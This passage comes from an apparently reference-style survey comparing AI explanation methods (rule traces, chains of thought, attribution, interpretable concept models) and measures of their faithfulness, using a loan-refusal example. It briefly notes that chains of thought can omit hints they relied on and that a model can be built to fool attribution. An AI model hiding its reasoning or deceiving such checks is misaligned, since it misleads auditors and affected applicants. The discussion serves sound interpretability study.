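| Features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into simpler parts | Agreement | A feature can help rebuild an activation without affecting the output |
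| Chain of thought | Agreement | Training doesn't tie the text to the computation |

These verdicts rest on earlier research, not on a new experiment comparing the types. They are better read as missing guarantees than as proof that every such explanation is wrong, and according to the paper, each method can succeed in principle. For example, the experiment that swapped the Texas feature for a California one tested agreement directly. The verdict on chains of thought is also too sweeping, because the mistakes that Lanham and colleagues inserted often changed the answers to algebra questions, so the text and the computation were clearly connected on that task.

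A rule trace like MYCIN's should meet both conditions. A reader can predict from the printed rules what removing one will do, and the rule interpreter processes the shorter list the same way it processed the longer one.

Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs and propose a rival to all the types in the table, a language model called Steerling-8B. Its training data carries labels for over 33,000 concepts, and the model's score for each possible next token is a sum:

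score = contributions of the named concepts + remainder

If the score for "refuse" is 3.0, with 2.0 from "heavy debts", 0.7 from "poor district" and 0.3 from the remainder, removing "poor district" lowers the score to exactly 2.3. The explanation therefore agrees perfectly with the model for changes to these contributions. The model was also trained on texts with missing words, so an input with a word removed resembles its training data.

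Their full definition of an interpretable model resembles most of this reference's checklist. The concepts must be part of the computation (execution), predict the effects of changes (dependence), account for a stated share of the output (completeness) and have accurate descriptions (meaning). The definition has no condition for correctness.

Meaning is the hardest of these to guarantee. The paper gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Similarly, "heavy debts" could also carry information about the applicant's postcode. Its contribution of 2.0 would still be exact, but the label would mislead the applicant. The sum also doesn't explain why the earlier layers of the network activated a concept.

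By the company's own measurements, Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. If others confirm this, building in explanations reduces performance only modestly at that size. Built-in explanations don't help a bank that already rents an ordinary model.

### Whether the measures of faithfulness work

Any ranking by faithfulness needs a way to measure it, and the measures disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that common measures can put the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of them are easy to apply to the loan:

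sufficiency = score with all the facts − score with only the stated reason (lower is better)

comprehensiveness = score with all the facts − score without the stated reason (higher is better)

The score here is the chance of refusal. Suppose one notice to the applicant gives repayments as the reason and another gives the postcode:

| Stated reason | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
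| Repayments | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Postcode | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |

Sufficiency measures how far a reason supports the refusal by itself, and comprehensiveness measures how much the refusal weakens without that reason. Although both are calculated correctly, they give the two notices different rankings. The notice about repayments scores higher on sufficiency, and the one about the postcode scores higher on comprehensiveness.

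Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is not enough, and that the rest of the requirement has to come from the setting. They studied the notice that United States law requires lenders to send when they refuse credit, which must give the "principal reasons". One bank proposed to choose these reasons with a kind of Shapley value, and they found that the purpose of the notice justifies some of the bank's choices but leaves others open. For an applicant who suspects discrimination, comprehensiveness is the more useful measure in this example, because the bank could satisfy sufficiency without mentioning the postcode.

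A faithfulness measure can also fail to identify the more faithful explanation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested seven measures on explanations whose faithfulness they had arranged in advance. For the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", they would give one copy of a model the false fact that Berlin is the capital and another copy the false fact that London is. Both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. A working measure should therefore give the first copy a higher faithfulness score for the explanation about Berlin than for the one about London. They counted how often each measure scored the correct explanation higher, which guessing would achieve half the time.

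In tests on two small models and four kinds of task, all seven measures often failed to beat guessing. The measures included inserting random words, simulatability, and the four ways of corrupting a chain of thought that Lanham and colleagues introduced. Measures with graded scores did better than pass/fail measures.

A weakness of the test is that the researchers had to assume each copy used its false fact, because in the main experiments they wrote the explanations themselves and placed the false facts in the prompt. The result is still plausible, because some of the measures use little information. For example, replacing either explanation with dots might leave the answer at "no", in which case the measure wouldn't distinguish between them.

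The earlier experiments' findings about particular steps and hints still hold. The problem arises when someone turns such tests into an overall faithfulness score and uses it to rank explanations. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness measures to explanations from four models on a set of common-sense questions. The measures disagreed on 48% of the explanations on average, and the highest rate for any one model was 54%.

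### Which explanations help a reader predict the model

Simulatability avoids some of these disputes because different types of explanation can take the same test. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had three small language models answer questions about passages from Wikipedia. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, with or without an explanation of the first answer. The table gives the change in the share of predictions that matched exactly:

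| Explanation of the first answer | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +18.4 to +24.0 |
| The sentence with the highest attribution score | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| That sentence and its most important words | +8.1 to +8.9 |
| Self-explanation written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Attribution results rewritten as fluent prose | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| The most important words alone | −1.1 to +0.6 |

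The chain of thought ranked above feature attribution, which ranked above an explanation written afterwards. The format mattered as much as the type of explanation. A whole sentence from the passage helped far more than single words, and most of the benefit disappeared when a language model rewrote the attribution results in smoother prose.

The chain of thought's lead doesn't mean that it described the model best. Chains of thought written by the Llama model raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24.0 points, but they also raised that of predictions about the other two models by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage or the task. In one of the paper's examples, the model wrote in its chain of thought that the passage doesn't mention an office, and the second question was when that office was founded, so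 the chain of thought practically gave the answer.

The predictor can also do well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), language models predicted how other models would classify texts, for example which profession they would assign to a person based on a biography. Half of the classifications were wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct class would score 50%. Yet predictors scored over 70% on several datasets with only the task description and the class names. They seem to have made many of the same mistakes as the other models.

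Adding concepts, attribution scores or written rationales made little difference. For "dentist", one method gave concepts about teeth and dentistry and another gave concepts about professors and scholarships, but both produced the same average score, 0.712.

Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class 0" forced the predictors to use the explanations, but then the best "explanation" revealed only that Class 0 was "surgeon". So a test could rank an explanation first because it leaks the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also measured its gains with language models as readers, although its comparison with other models' explanations controls for part of the problem.

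People may use explanations differently. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested human users as well as language models, but it studied only models' own verbal explanations, not the rival types. The survey by Lyu and colleagues includes an older comparison in which people predicted a model's decisions more accurately with "anchors" than with LIME. An anchor is a small set of facts that is enough to determine the decision, such as "repayments over 35% and this postcode mean refusal, whatever else is true". It reads like a rule, so people can apply it to the next case.

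The evidence gives even less support for ranking explanation types by how well they help people make their own decisions. The experiments on house prices and fact-checking mainly compared help that favoured one answer with help that covered every side. They didn't compare an executed trace with a circuit or a set of similar cases, so a claim that one of these types leads to better decisions than another would need its own experiment.

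### Choosing by audience and question

The ranking of explanations thus depends on the measure. A trace of executed rules is among the most faithful explanations available, but auditors and students responded more to justifications, which may have no connection to the program. A chain of thought did best in Hong and Roth's test of prediction but fails Madsen and colleagues' test of agreement.

A common response is that the choice of explanation method should depend on the audience. In *Clash of the Explainers*, Methnani, Dignum and Theodorou (2023) argue that no method suits every situation and propose a system that chooses one. It starts with a description of the person, including what they know, what they value and why they want an explanation. It then treats the available methods as arguments in a graph like Dung's and picks one that survives. In their example, an estate agency explains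 a predicted house price to a seller.

Because the system records its reasons, the seller could challenge the choice of method. But Methnani and colleagues assume that the description of the person is accurate, and they leave testing on people for future work.

Everett's results support part of this view, since different content served different purposes. A programmer looking for a faulty rule needs the trace, a doctor asking whether the rule is medically sound needs the justification, and an applicant asking whether the postcode mattered needs the counterfactual test.

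However, when matching an explanation to its audience, it is safer to go by the question people are asking than by what they find satisfying. The evidence about acceptance suggests that satisfying them would usually mean giving a justification, whether or not it described the decision. Shanklin and colleagues cite work warning that when several explanations are possible, a provider can choose one that is hard to contest.

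Even the question is not always enough, because people can't ask about a factor they haven't thought of. Feature attribution has an advantage here because it scores every fact on the form, including those nobody suspects. The bank could use the scores to choose which facts to test, then change each one in a realistic application and see whether the decision changes. This would reveal a model's use of the postcode, though the scores might miss it if the model was designed to deceive the attribution method.

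### The types against the five claims

The table sets the explanation types against the checklist. "Not claimed" means that this type of explanation doesn't describe the steps the system took.

| Explanation | Execution | Dependence | Completeness | Meaning | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace of executed rules or code | Secured by design | Easy to test by removing a step | Largely secured within the program, but not for whoever or whatever wrote it | Names can mislead | Not shown; the reasons behind the rules are missing |
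| Chain of thought | Shows only that the model wrote the text | Varies by task; edits can test it | Often fails, as with unmentioned hints | Not secured | Readers can check the stated facts and steps |
| Self-explanation written after the answer | Not secured | The answer can't depend on the text; input changes can test the stated reasons | Often fails | Not secured | Readers can check the stated facts |
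| Argument graph that computes the decision | Secured for the calculation | Easy to test by changing an argument | Fails for whatever influenced the scores | Scores are hard to interpret | People can challenge it, but the graph can't settle who is right |
| Arguments written on request | Not claimed | Not secured | Not secured | Not secured | Seeing both sides helps some readers, mainly when the model is wrong |
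| Feature attribution | Not claimed | Estimated, but methods disagree | Covers every listed fact, but a model can be built to fool it | Single words often lack context | Not shown |
| Counterfactual explanation | Not claimed | Shown for the change that someone tested | Leaves out changes nobody tried | Clear if the change is to a named fact | Not shown |
| Similar past cases | Not claimed | Similarity doesn't prove influence | Not secured | The reader has to guess what the cases share | Not shown |
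| Circuit | Supported if interventions confirm it | Testable by intervention | Usually covers one prompt and part of the network | Labels need testing | Not shown |
| Model built to be interpretable | Secured for the readable part | Exact in an additive concept model | Reports a remainder, but doesn't explain why concepts became active | Concepts can carry hidden information | Not shown |
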